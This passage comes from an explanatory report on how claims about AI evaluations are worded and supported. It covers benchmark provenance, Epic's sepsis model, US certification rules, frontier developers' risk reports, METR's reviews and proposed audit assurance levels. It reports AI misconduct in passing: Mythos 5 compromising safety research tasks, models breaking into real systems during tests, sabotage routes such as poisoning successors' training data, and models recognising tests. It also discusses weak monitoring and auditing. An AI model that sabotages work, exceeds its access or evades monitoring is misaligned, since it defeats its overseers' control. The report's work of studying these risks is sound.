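| Completeness | How much of a 28-field description of the benchmark is available? | It does not judge whether the test is any good |
| Provenance | Did the developer or an outsider report the score, and what risks does the benchmark carry? | Evaluators describe their own relationship to the developer |
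| Comparability | Do scores differ by more than 5% between setups or reporting parties? | It ignores differences due to chance |

The database also records which test each score came from. For example, the claim "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" traces back to accuracy on MATH-500, a smaller benchmark. A claim about all of MATH would be broader than that result.

The database covers 5,816 models and about 102,000 results. At least one basic setting, such as the limit on answer length, was missing for 96.5% of the scores. Only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. The researchers could compare 181 groups of scores across organisations, and in 52% of these groups the scores differed by more than the 5% threshold. Those groups are a tiny and probably unusual part of the record, so this does not mean that half of all published scores are unreliable.

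Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries gave none of the basic test settings, while the outsiders' entries gave 17% of them on average. But only developers can provide some information, such as the source of the training data. Interviewees in a study listed by MCML, a machine-learning centre in Munich, described such disclosures as a low priority unless they helped sell the product or satisfied a rule.

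Publishing the settings would not always let outsiders reproduce a result. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that some of Anthropic's strongest results depended on internal testing software or computing budgets that outsiders lack. It found similar practices in cards from OpenAI and Google.

The signals describe the evidence for a score, so they do not support a verdict on the model. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* accepts a sentence such as "There are no reported safety evaluations for this model in the corpus", but rejects "This model is the safest". A missing entry means the corpus has no report, not that the model did badly.

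### Epic's sepsis model

Vendors of finished products often publish less than model developers do, and their customers may act on a single figure. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, offers hospitals a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

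In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published an independent test of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They looked back at 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre in 2018 and 2019, and compared the model's scores with which patients developed sepsis. About 7% did. The AUC was 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

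Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. Tuning the threshold could have reduced either missed cases or false alarms, but only by increasing the other. It could not have raised the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

Other hospitals got different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Epic's figures may therefore have been accurate for some hospitals, but the claim was too broad because a hospital had no good reason to expect the same performance on its own patients.

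The counting method also matters. Many researchers judge the model by one figure per patient, such as the highest score during the stay, but a nurse sees a series of scores and cannot know which will be the highest.

Epic released a second version in November 2022. It trains on each hospital's own data and uses a standard definition of sepsis, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested this version on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. Its AUC was much higher, at 0.82 to 0.92, but results still varied considerably between institutions and many alerts were false. The researchers advised every hospital to run its own test.

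### The source-attribute rule

For a short time, US rules required vendors to give hospitals some of the missing information. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the certification programme for electronic health records. More than 96% of US hospitals use certified software, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*. In January 2024, ONC (2024) published a rule revising the requirements for software that supports clinical decisions.

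From January 2025, a vendor that supplied a predictive tool as part of certified software had to give users 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what they covered:

- who built the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use and patients
- its known risks and limits
- the data it learned from
- how the vendor validated it and how well it performed
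- how the vendor would maintain and monitor it

The vendor also had to manage the tool's risks. These duties mattered most for tools outside the medical device rules, such as Epic's model, because no regulator had reviewed their labels.

In December 2025, ONC proposed removing what it called the "model card" requirements. It cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's deregulatory policy, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation*. The final rule of October 2026 removed both the source attributes and the risk-management duty, although ONC scaled back other parts of the proposal, cutting 14 of the programme's 60 criteria instead of 34 (Landi, *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, 2026). The rule takes effect 60 days after its publication on 28 October, except for some parts that take effect on 1 January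 2027 (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026).

ONC's argument about usefulness has some merit, since a busy doctor is unlikely to read 31 entries before acting on an alert. But the requirement had been in force for less than a year when ONC proposed to drop it, which left little time to demonstrate a benefit. The hospital committee that chooses the software is also more likely than the doctor to read the entries. It can still ask for the same information in a contract, although a small hospital may not have the bargaining power to get it.

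### Repairing "94% accurate"

Regulators have challenged headline accuracy claims from two vendors, Workado and Pieces Technologies. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* suggests asking, for any such claim, what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two.

Suppose a vendor advertises a sepsis alert as "94% accurate". It tested the alert on 10,000 hospital stays, 500 of which involved sepsis. The alert flagged 350 of those 500 stays and 450 of the other 9,500. It was right about 9,400 stays (350 with sepsis and 9,050 without), or 94% of them. But a program that never raised an alert would have been 95% accurate, because 9,500 of the stays did not involve sepsis.

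The vendor can repair the claim by adding six things:

| Missing part | What the vendor adds |
|---|---|
| Population | Adults staying at three general hospitals in Ohio |
| Comparison | The nurses' existing checklist, applied to the same patients, flagged 280 of the 500 with sepsis and 900 of the others |
| Error types | 150 missed cases and 450 false alerts |
| Date | January to June 2026 |
| Version | 3.2, at the default alert threshold |
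| Known failures | The alert missed 40 of the 80 sepsis cases that followed surgery |

The product page could then read:

> "We tested version 3.2 of the alert at its default threshold on 10,000 adult stays at three Ohio hospitals between January and June 2026. It flagged 350 of the 500 patients with sepsis before a doctor ordered treatment, compared with 280 for the nurses' checklist. It also flagged 450 patients without sepsis, compared with 900 for the checklist. The alert missed half of the sepsis cases that followed surgery. We have not tested it on children."

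The phrase "before a doctor ordered treatment" excludes later alerts, which could count as successes in the statistics without helping the patient. The comparison makes the product look better than the figure alone did, because the alert caught more cases than the checklist and raised half as many false alarms. But a hospital with a large surgical ward now has a reason to ask for another test.

If a vendor thinks nobody will read six sentences in an advertisement, it could use a shorter version, such as "Caught 7 in 10 sepsis cases in a 2026 test at three hospitals; more than half of its alerts were false", with a link to the rest. A much shorter claim would hide either the missed cases or the false alerts.

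## How frontier AI developers word their safety conclusions

Developers of frontier models mostly state their safety conclusions in words rather than numbers, because they are judging the risk of disasters that have not happened. A hospital, by contrast, can count the sepsis cases that an alert missed. Developers publish these conclusions in system cards and in risk reports, which set out a developer's overall argument about the dangers of its models. A few phrases recur, and each needs different evidence.

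| Conclusion | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The developer rules a capability out | Anthropic on Claude Opus 4 and catastrophic hacking, 2025 | The model failed a test that any model with the capability would very probably pass, despite a serious effort at elicitation |
| The model does not reach a threshold | Anthropic on Mythos 5.2 and novel biological weapons, November 2026 | A threshold, and a result that would count as reaching it, both fixed before the test |
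| The developer cannot rule a capability out | OpenAI on Astra and advanced hacking, August 2026 | What the tests found so far, and what further evidence would settle the question |
| The developer treats a capability as present | Anthropic on Mythos 5 and known biological weapons, June 2026 | Tests showing that the extra safeguards work, and records showing that they run everywhere the claim covers |
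| The model reaches a threshold | OpenAI on Astra, September 2026 | A demonstration, with the tools and access the model had |
| The risk is "very low but not negligible" | Anthropic on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | An argument covering every serious route to harm, and the range of probabilities the words stand for |

"Cannot rule out" is the easiest of these to justify, since it is true of any model that nobody has tested. It becomes informative when the developer explains what prompted it and later returns to the question. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported "preliminary evidence" that its Astra model "may meet" the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* changed this to "We now believe Astra meets" the threshold. The change mattered because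 OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches a Critical threshold, even if the company has no plans to release it.

A developer can also take precautions without first concluding whether a model has a dangerous capability. Coulton (2025), in a short Bloomberg Government notice titled *OpenAI*, reported that the company was assuming new models could pose a "high" risk. When it released Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it would "treat the model as having" what it calls CB-1 capabilities, which concern chemical and biological weapons that already exist. By September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 has these capabilities, meaning that it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make such a weapon. The June statement describes a policy, whereas the September one is a claim about the model that further tests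 could contradict.

A precautionary claim needs little evidence about the model but a lot about the safeguards. Anthropic first released models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed in August 2026 that the filters had not run on some contractors' chats until April 2026. For those eleven months, it was wrong to assume that the filters covered all use of the models.

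The meaning of "not reached" depends on where the developer sets the threshold and how precisely it words it. In 2025 Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous chemical, biological and nuclear capabilities because it did not yet "consistently or completely" help people through the key bottleneck stages (quoted in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*). This wording would also fit a model that helped with most stages most of the time.

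### The biology judgement on Mythos 5.2

A model reaches Anthropic's higher biological threshold, CB-2, if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon. Anthropic judged in June 2026 that Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In September it held the same view of Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". In November it concluded that Mythos 5.2 also fell short.

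*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the evidence from the system card. Participants had 16 hours to complete a task with the model's help. One scenario involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare earths. Twenty-seven of the 32 participants said they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overestimate how novel its ideas were.

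Fifteen working days is about 120 hours, so the model made the work roughly seven times faster. But the threshold concerns replacing experts, and the low feasibility scores are more direct evidence about that. The highest-rated submission also came from a team of bacteriophage experts, which is weak evidence that expertise still mattered. "Not reached" therefore seems reasonable if feasibility is the deciding measure.

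Mowshowitz agrees with the judgement but asks what higher number would have changed it. Without an answer, the time saved could double again and Anthropic could still write "not reached". Anthropic could fix this by announcing before the next test which result would count as reaching the threshold, such as a feasibility score of 6 from a team without specialists. Mowshowitz also doubts that this kind of test would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

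There is little evidence because it takes a lot of work to collect. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, which covers the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, notes that the judgement depends on tests that need a lot of human labour. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May. The tests with human participants had 16 people in each scenario, some of them in the same team, so a few unusually good or bad participants could change the result.

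### "Very low but not negligible"

In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of a model acting on its own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 used nearly the same words in February 2026. Because this phrase describes a risk, it covers how likely people or models are to cause harm as well as what they could do.

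"Not negligible" means that the risk is not zero, but it could describe a risk of one in 100 or one in 100,000. Anthropic supported its conclusion by examining eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors, and arguing that each contributed little risk. But if each route had a 0.5% chance of leading to catastrophe, the total could be as high as 4%, which few people would call very low.

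The phrase is also easy to misreport. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) left out "very" when it covered the February report, describing the risk as "low, but not negligible". The omission matters because Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August, and a reader who relied on the Axios version would have seen no change.

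Anthropic sometimes compares a model's risk with that of earlier models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes "very low alignment risk, though higher than for previous Sonnet models". The comparison is helpful because risk can rise over several models while staying "very low". Comparisons are less helpful as the main argument for a rating. In July 2026 Anthropic rated Claude Opus 5 as very low risk partly because it had given Fable 5 the same rating and Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties. If the rating for Fable 5 was too low, the one for Opus 5 probably was too.

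### Stein-Perlman's argument

In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, argued that developers' test reports mostly fail to support their safety claims. The argument has four premises:

1. **Developers rely on tests of dangerous capabilities to show that their models are safe.** OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all publish results for this purpose.
2. **Many of the results look strong.** OpenAI's o3 did well on one of four biology tests and matched or beat human experts on the other three. Another OpenAI system, Deep Research, solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges.
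3. **Developers do not explain why such results indicate safety.** They seldom say what score would have changed their minds. Anthropic pointed out that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but a weaker model can still be dangerous.
4. **The true abilities are probably greater than the scores suggest.** Developers' elicitation is often poor, and they publish too little for outsiders to tell how poor.

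A reader therefore cannot conclude from the published scores that the model is safe, but that doesn't mean it is dangerous. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman still thought that Meta's model lacked dangerous hacking abilities, which would mean that Meta's conclusion was correct even though its test was bad.

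The third premise has the best support, because anyone can check whether a report names a threshold. For example, Anthropic wrote in its Claude Sonnet 3.7 report that models now did so well on LAB-Bench, a biology test, that the test could no longer rule anything out. It then reported that Claude 4 scored below the threshold on the same test, without mentioning that problem.

The fourth premise is weaker. Stein-Perlman describes the elicitation examples as cherry-picked and says public information does not allow a systematic analysis, but then concludes that reported abilities are "substantially" weaker than true ones overall. A few chosen examples cannot show that. In one of them, Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 on part of a research test, while METR, an organisation that tests models' ability to work on their own, had got 0.51. Anthropic had said the two scores were not directly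 comparable, and AI Lab Watch only assumed that weaker elicitation explained the gap.

The scoring method can matter just as much. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, giving the model one attempt at each task. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Which figure is right depends on the claim. Allowing several attempts is appropriate if a user could easily pick out the best result, but not if the first mistake would end the work.

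Developers have addressed some of these objections in later documents. OpenAI explained in plain terms what reaching its Critical threshold for hacking means, and Anthropic now publishes arguments as well as scores. But developers still do not always say what result would overturn a conclusion. Reed and colleagues also found this omission, and Mowshowitz complained about it in November 2026.

### Simula's comparison of system cards

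Simula compared Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four of the company's earlier cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It did not assess the models. The clearest problem it found was how Anthropic presented bad news. Results from UK AISI, placed deep in the card, indicated that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The model and its safeguards were also worse at blocking malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads and at handling conversations about self-harm.

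Anthropic published these results, but Simula objects that they appear beneath a reassuring headline. The objection is fair, although "seven times" also needs context, since it could mean a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 10% to 70%. A calibrated summary would give both rates and say that the model had become worse in this respect. Simula found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

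Anthropic did better than the other two companies on comparisons with competitors' models and on disclosing when test questions had leaked into training data, although it had stopped publishing some details about the leaks. It had also added a safeguard that lowers the model's performance on some advanced tasks without telling users. This complicates any claim based on outside tests, because a tester might mistake the safeguard's effect for a limit of the model.

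### METR's three reviews

METR has reviewed three of Anthropic's reports in detail. For each major claim, it asks whether Anthropic explained the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR agrees with the claim. METR increasingly accepted Anthropic's conclusions while rejecting the arguments for them.

| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models** | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models |
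| **Risk** | Sabotage by the model | Sabotage by the model | Catastrophe from automated research |
| **Does METR agree that the risk is very low?** | Yes | Yes, but not negligible | Yes |
| **Does the report's evidence support this?** | Yes, with some weak points | Several supporting claims are weak | No |
| **Other evidence METR used** | Experience with earlier models | Weeks of public use without a major incident | METR's own tests and months of public use |

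METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) found the evidence for the most important parts of Anthropic's argument rigorous enough to support its conclusion. METR still had three significant objections, including that Anthropic was too confident that the models had not recognised its tests. It also rejected some evidence as irrelevant. Anthropic had listed Opus 4's vulnerability to manipulated prompts among the signs that the model could not carry out complex plans, but METR replied that a model can be easy to trick and still be capable.

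METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. One was that training had not directly rewarded or punished the model for what it wrote in its reasoning, since that would make the reasoning a less reliable guide to the model's behaviour. Anthropic first answered that the amount of such training had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised its report. Anthropic seems to have made the original claim in good faith, but nobody had checked it carefully enough.

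METR's March 2026 *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* covers the first version of the report on Opus 4.6. Two of Anthropic's four main claims show why "we found no evidence" should be accompanied by a statement of how likely the assessment was to find such evidence. Anthropic claimed that its assessment had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent goals in the model, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. METR agreed with the first claim but was uncertain about the second, so it could not tell how much the lack of evidence meant.

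METR added that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new display of ability. Weeks without a major incident are weak evidence that the risk is low. If the model had been public for four weeks, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about three major incidents every four weeks, or 39 a year. Sabotage that contributes to a later catastrophe might also leave no visible sign for months. Public use is better evidence about ability, because many people try to get impressive results from a new model and publish them when they succeed.

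METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) concerns the danger that a model could automate research and speed it up enough to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not replace even its entry-level researchers. Most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy to show this, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

The survey asked whether the model could, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 40% would tick the same box as someone who thought it was 0.1%. Even a unanimous result would have been consistent with a risk far above "very low". METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

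Five of the 16 did not choose the lowest answer at first; three thought a replacement was likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five, but not the others, and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. An accurate summary would have been that, after the follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, but it had received only summaries of the conversations.

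METR also found two gaps in the reasoning. Anthropic had used AI research as an early warning for other fields without arguing that automation would become dangerous in AI research first. It had also treated full automation as the only danger, although a model that ran every experiment while people chose the direction could still speed up progress enormously. METR agreed that the risk was very low and that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, but was uncertain whether that inability was enough to establish that the risk was very low.

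### True, supported, and supported by something else

The May review separates three questions that a single word such as "safe" merges:

| Question | METR's answer in May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Is the risk very low? | Yes |
| Does the evidence in Anthropic's report establish this? | No |
| Does all the evidence available in May establish this? | Yes, thanks to METR's tests and the lack of credible reports that the model had automated any key field |

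If METR had relied only on the evidence in the original report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. So by METR's assessment, Anthropic overclaimed, even though its conclusion was probably true.

This distinction matters most when a company decides whether to release a model. Months of public use can support a claim in May but could not have supported it in February, before that use had happened. If a developer could always rely on such evidence, it could release any model first and justify the decision afterwards. This would work for mild risks that appear quickly and the developer can reverse, but for a catastrophe the evidence might come too late.

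The later evidence also does not automatically apply to the next model. METR limited its May conclusion to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, excluding the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. The observation that Opus 4.6 had caused no trouble was useful mainly for that model, whereas a sound argument about how to rule out a capability would have been useful for both models.

Outside reviews also have limits. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the two 2026 reviews but did not, and METR wants to end such general vetoes. After the October review, METR acknowledged that it had taken many answers on trust and that its methods would not work against a developer determined to game the process. In March it had repeated that all five employees changed their answers, and it corrected the count only in May, after Anthropic gave it more information.

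### What changed in later versions

Anthropic revised its reports in response to METR. After the March revision, METR dropped two significant and six minor objections. In May it dropped one significant objection because it expected Anthropic to correct the survey count. For the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, METR still recommends its review of the February version, which shows what Anthropic claimed before the March revision.

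Some corrections narrow a claim's scope. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that testers had tried to defeat only one key component of a monitoring system, and that two passages about future risks did not cover all future alignment risks. A dated list of changes at the front of the document records both corrections, so readers who quoted the earlier version can see what to fix.

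The August 2026 report made larger changes. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment to "low" after its models broke into real systems during tests. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), all the incidents behind the change happened in an area where the company's monitoring sampled only 0.2% of activity. A random sample of that size would have about a 1 in 170 chance of including at least one of three incidents, so a lack of alarms from that area was almost no evidence of safety.

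Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August rates severe misalignment that is pervasive and unknown to the company as "very unlikely". In four supporting claims, each based on different evidence, the report rates it as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Whether these claims together justify "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. Suppose "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, and that each piece of evidence alone would lower a starting estimate of 50% to its figure. If all four are independent, together they lower it to about 2%. If they share one weakness, such as the model recognising when it is being tested, the estimate could stay near 20%.

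Anthropic added a section on limitations, where it concedes that models may have stronger hidden capabilities, or recognise tests more often, than it believes. METR had raised similar concerns in earlier reviews. But Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company concedes several objections without changing its conclusions. An admission of doubt affects calibration only if it lowers the stated confidence or widens the range. Mowshowitz also notes that the trust that helps govern Anthropic had not requested an external review of the August report, though it could have.

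The August report also changed the thresholds for automated AI research and for novel weapons, so "not reached" in August may not mean the same thing as "not reached" in February. For research, the company now considers how much AI speeds up the work as well as whether it could replace researchers, which addresses part of METR's May criticism. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

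By November the margin below the research threshold had become very thin. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. He disputes the company's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold. If the threshold is a doubling, that range supports "we cannot rule it out" better than "not reached".

### OpenAI's adoption of safety cases

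OpenAI has also moved towards structured arguments. In September 2026, it made full safety cases a long-term goal but acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. In November, it announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced them. A model now needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

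"We use safety cases" is a claim about how a company works, and it can be true even if the case for a particular model is poor, as the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft was. To rely on a case, an outsider would need to see its top claim, the conditions attached to it and any unresolved doubts. METR could tell that Anthropic's conclusion about automated research was better than the argument for it only because Anthropic had published the argument.

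## Third-party audit reports on AI

METR acknowledged that it had taken many of Anthropic's answers on trust. With more time and deeper access, it could have checked them and worded its conclusions more strongly. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues built on this idea with a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much of a frontier developer's account an auditor could check.

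### The four levels

| Level | Duration | Access | Example conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Requests to several versions of a model through its API (the connection outside programs use), with safety filters on or off; an organisation chart; written statements from the company | After three weeks of testing through the API, the auditor "found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks" |
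| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Partial access to the internals of key systems; samples of training logs; records of computing use; safety cases; staff interviews | The auditor "independently reproduced the company's internal capability evaluations" and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | The auditor has "continuous visibility into all major training runs and deployments", and computing records show no undisclosed run above an agreed size |
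| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, inspections at short notice and several independently chosen audit teams | Hardware checks and secure logs confirm that the company kept to agreed limits on training for dangerous capabilities, "even accounting for potential evasion attempts" |

At AAL-1, an auditor can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, basic failures in safeguards, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. The auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, so it would miss undisclosed systems, deliberate concealment, and abilities that take more skill to elicit. Brundage and colleagues concede that people in some other fields would not call this an audit.

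An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, which can expose negligence, broken policies and cherry-picked test results, but only in the areas the auditor samples. If a company misreported four of its 40 internal evaluations, an auditor who reproduced ten at random would have a 30% chance of missing all four. An AAL-2 auditor also assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it, and could therefore miss a hidden training run.

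AAL-3 auditors can catch most concealment, because they follow training runs and releases as they happen. But they assume that their monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent, so a company that tampered with the monitoring equipment might fool them. AAL-4 is for situations where readers must assume that a well-funded company is trying to cheat, such as checking whether the United States and China are keeping an agreement on AI safety. Even at AAL-4, a completely new method of evasion could succeed.

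None of the four example conclusions is that a system is safe. Because they concern different subjects, it is hard to tell how access alone affects their wording. The effect is easier to see with a single claim, such as "Our filter against biological weapons runs on every conversation." Anthropic assumed something like this while its filters were not running on some contractors' chats.

| Level | The most an auditor could write |
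|---|---|
| AAL-1 | "The filter blocked our test requests. The company told us that it runs on all other traffic." |
| AAL-2 | "The filter ran on every conversation in our sample of logs from the public product. We did not sample contractors' chats." |
| AAL-3 | "Our monitoring shows that the filter has run on all recorded traffic since January, including use by staff and contractors." |
| AAL-4 | "The filter has run on all traffic since January, and our hardware checks would have revealed any significant use that bypassed it." |

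An AAL-1 auditor would probably have missed the problem with the contractors' chats. An AAL-2 auditor would have found it only by sampling those chats or interviewing someone who knew about them.

### Cost and progress

Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 or AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. They call these estimates very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

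"Frontier AI Auditing", published in January 2026, described AAL-1 as achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. It gave early 2027 as a possible date for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, if significant investment in both started soon.

Outside access has improved since then, but it is hard to say by how many levels. METR's reviews in 2026 used information that Anthropic had not published. But when METR examined the staff survey on automated research, it had only summaries of the follow-up conversations, whereas an AAL-2 auditor could have interviewed the employees. OpenAI's November plan to let four organisations assess its models and safeguards from inside the company sounds closer to AAL-2. Whether it reaches that level will depend partly on whether the assessors can inspect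 training logs, switch off safeguards and question staff from different departments.

### One level for an uneven audit

Under the proposal, the auditor's report states one level for the whole audit. This works if the auditor examined everything to about the same depth. But suppose an auditor spends six months studying a model's internals, receives only written statements about the security of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and never sees the company's internal tools. "AAL-2" would overstate how closely the auditor examined security, and "AAL-1" would understate the work on the model.

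The scale also combines confidence with scope. An AAL-1 audit covers a single system, while an AAL-3 audit covers the whole company. A team with full access to one model for a year might know a great deal about it, but none of the four levels describes that work.

Brundage and colleagues have good reason to want wider scope at the higher levels, because the whole may be unsafe even when its separate parts get good results. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still enable harm inside an agent that chains many actions. A company can also guard its public product well but its weights badly, and a thief who copied the weights could then run the model without the product's safeguards.

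A single level is also convenient for buyers. A health ministry could write "AAL-2 or above" into its contracts without comparing the details of each audit.

It would probably be better to attach a level to each conclusion. A conclusion about the whole company would then get the lowest level among the parts it depends on, or no level if the auditor had left any of those parts unexamined. The audit above might read "AAL-2 for the model's abilities, AAL-1 for the security of its weights, internal tools not examined". The company would be tempted to advertise only the AAL-2 rating.

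### When a conclusion expires

Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification", in which someone keeps a current record of the conditions on which a certificate depends and flags or downgrades the certificate after a material change. Similarly, in aviation, an organisation must apply to amend its approval if its changes take it outside the requirements. A simpler alternative to live certification is a fixed expiry date.

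Suppose an auditor certifies a coding agent that cannot browse the web, and the developer then gives it a browser. The developer should warn the auditor before making the change. Once the browser goes live, the certificate is flagged, and the auditor repeats the tests that browsing could affect. Depending on the results, the auditor restores the certificate, narrows it or withdraws it. A finding about how the company's board approves releases would remain valid, since the browser does not affect it.

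For this reason, different conclusions need checking at different intervals. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining a company's governance and safety culture once or twice a year, reviewing new models and serious incidents as they occur, and monitoring fast-changing settings automatically. A single periodic audit could not keep up with frequent changes. If material changes came at random, once a month on average, the chance that none would occur during a three-month audit is *e*⁻³, or about 5%, so the report would usually be out of date by the time it was finished.

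If the threshold for a material change is too low, auditors will suspend certificates so often that buyers start ignoring the suspensions. If it is too high, ten small changes could each fall below it and together produce a very different system. An auditor can reduce this second risk by comparing each new version with the one it audited, not the previous one.

Readers also need to learn when a certificate has lapsed, but a saved PDF does not update. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could run a public tracker showing each company's lead auditor and recent audit conclusions, and update it when something material changes.

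### Audit cards

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose a standard format for reporting the circumstances of an evaluation, either in a separate document or as part of a system card. They based the format, which has six headings, on 25 earlier papers and refined it after interviewing experts. They say evaluators should justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit the limits of their work throughout the card.

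The researchers then scored 20 reports on frontier systems, dated from October 2023 to February 2025. A report got 2 points for covering a heading comprehensively, 1 for covering it minimally and 0 for leaving it out.

| Heading | What the evaluator should report | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Expertise and background, in anonymous form if necessary | 0.75 |
| Scope | What the evaluation covered and why; what would make the findings obsolete; any plan to repeat it | 1.25 |
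| Method | The procedure, and how the scores bear on the question | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | How much of the system the auditors could see; whether safeguards were on; time, computing power and funding | 0.35 |
| Integrity | How the auditors came to be chosen, and who paid them | 0.15 |
| Review | Whether independent experts checked the methods; how to request a correction | 1.10 |

Thirteen of the 20 reports contained nothing about what access the evaluators had. "We found no dangerous abilities" means much less if the safety filters were on during the test, and readers cannot place an evaluation on the AAL scale without knowing the evaluators' access.

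Seventeen reports omitted how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Developers wrote many of these reports about their own models, so readers could guess the missing information there. But the sample also included seven reports from Apollo Research, METR and UK AISI, and all seven scored zero for disclosing this information.

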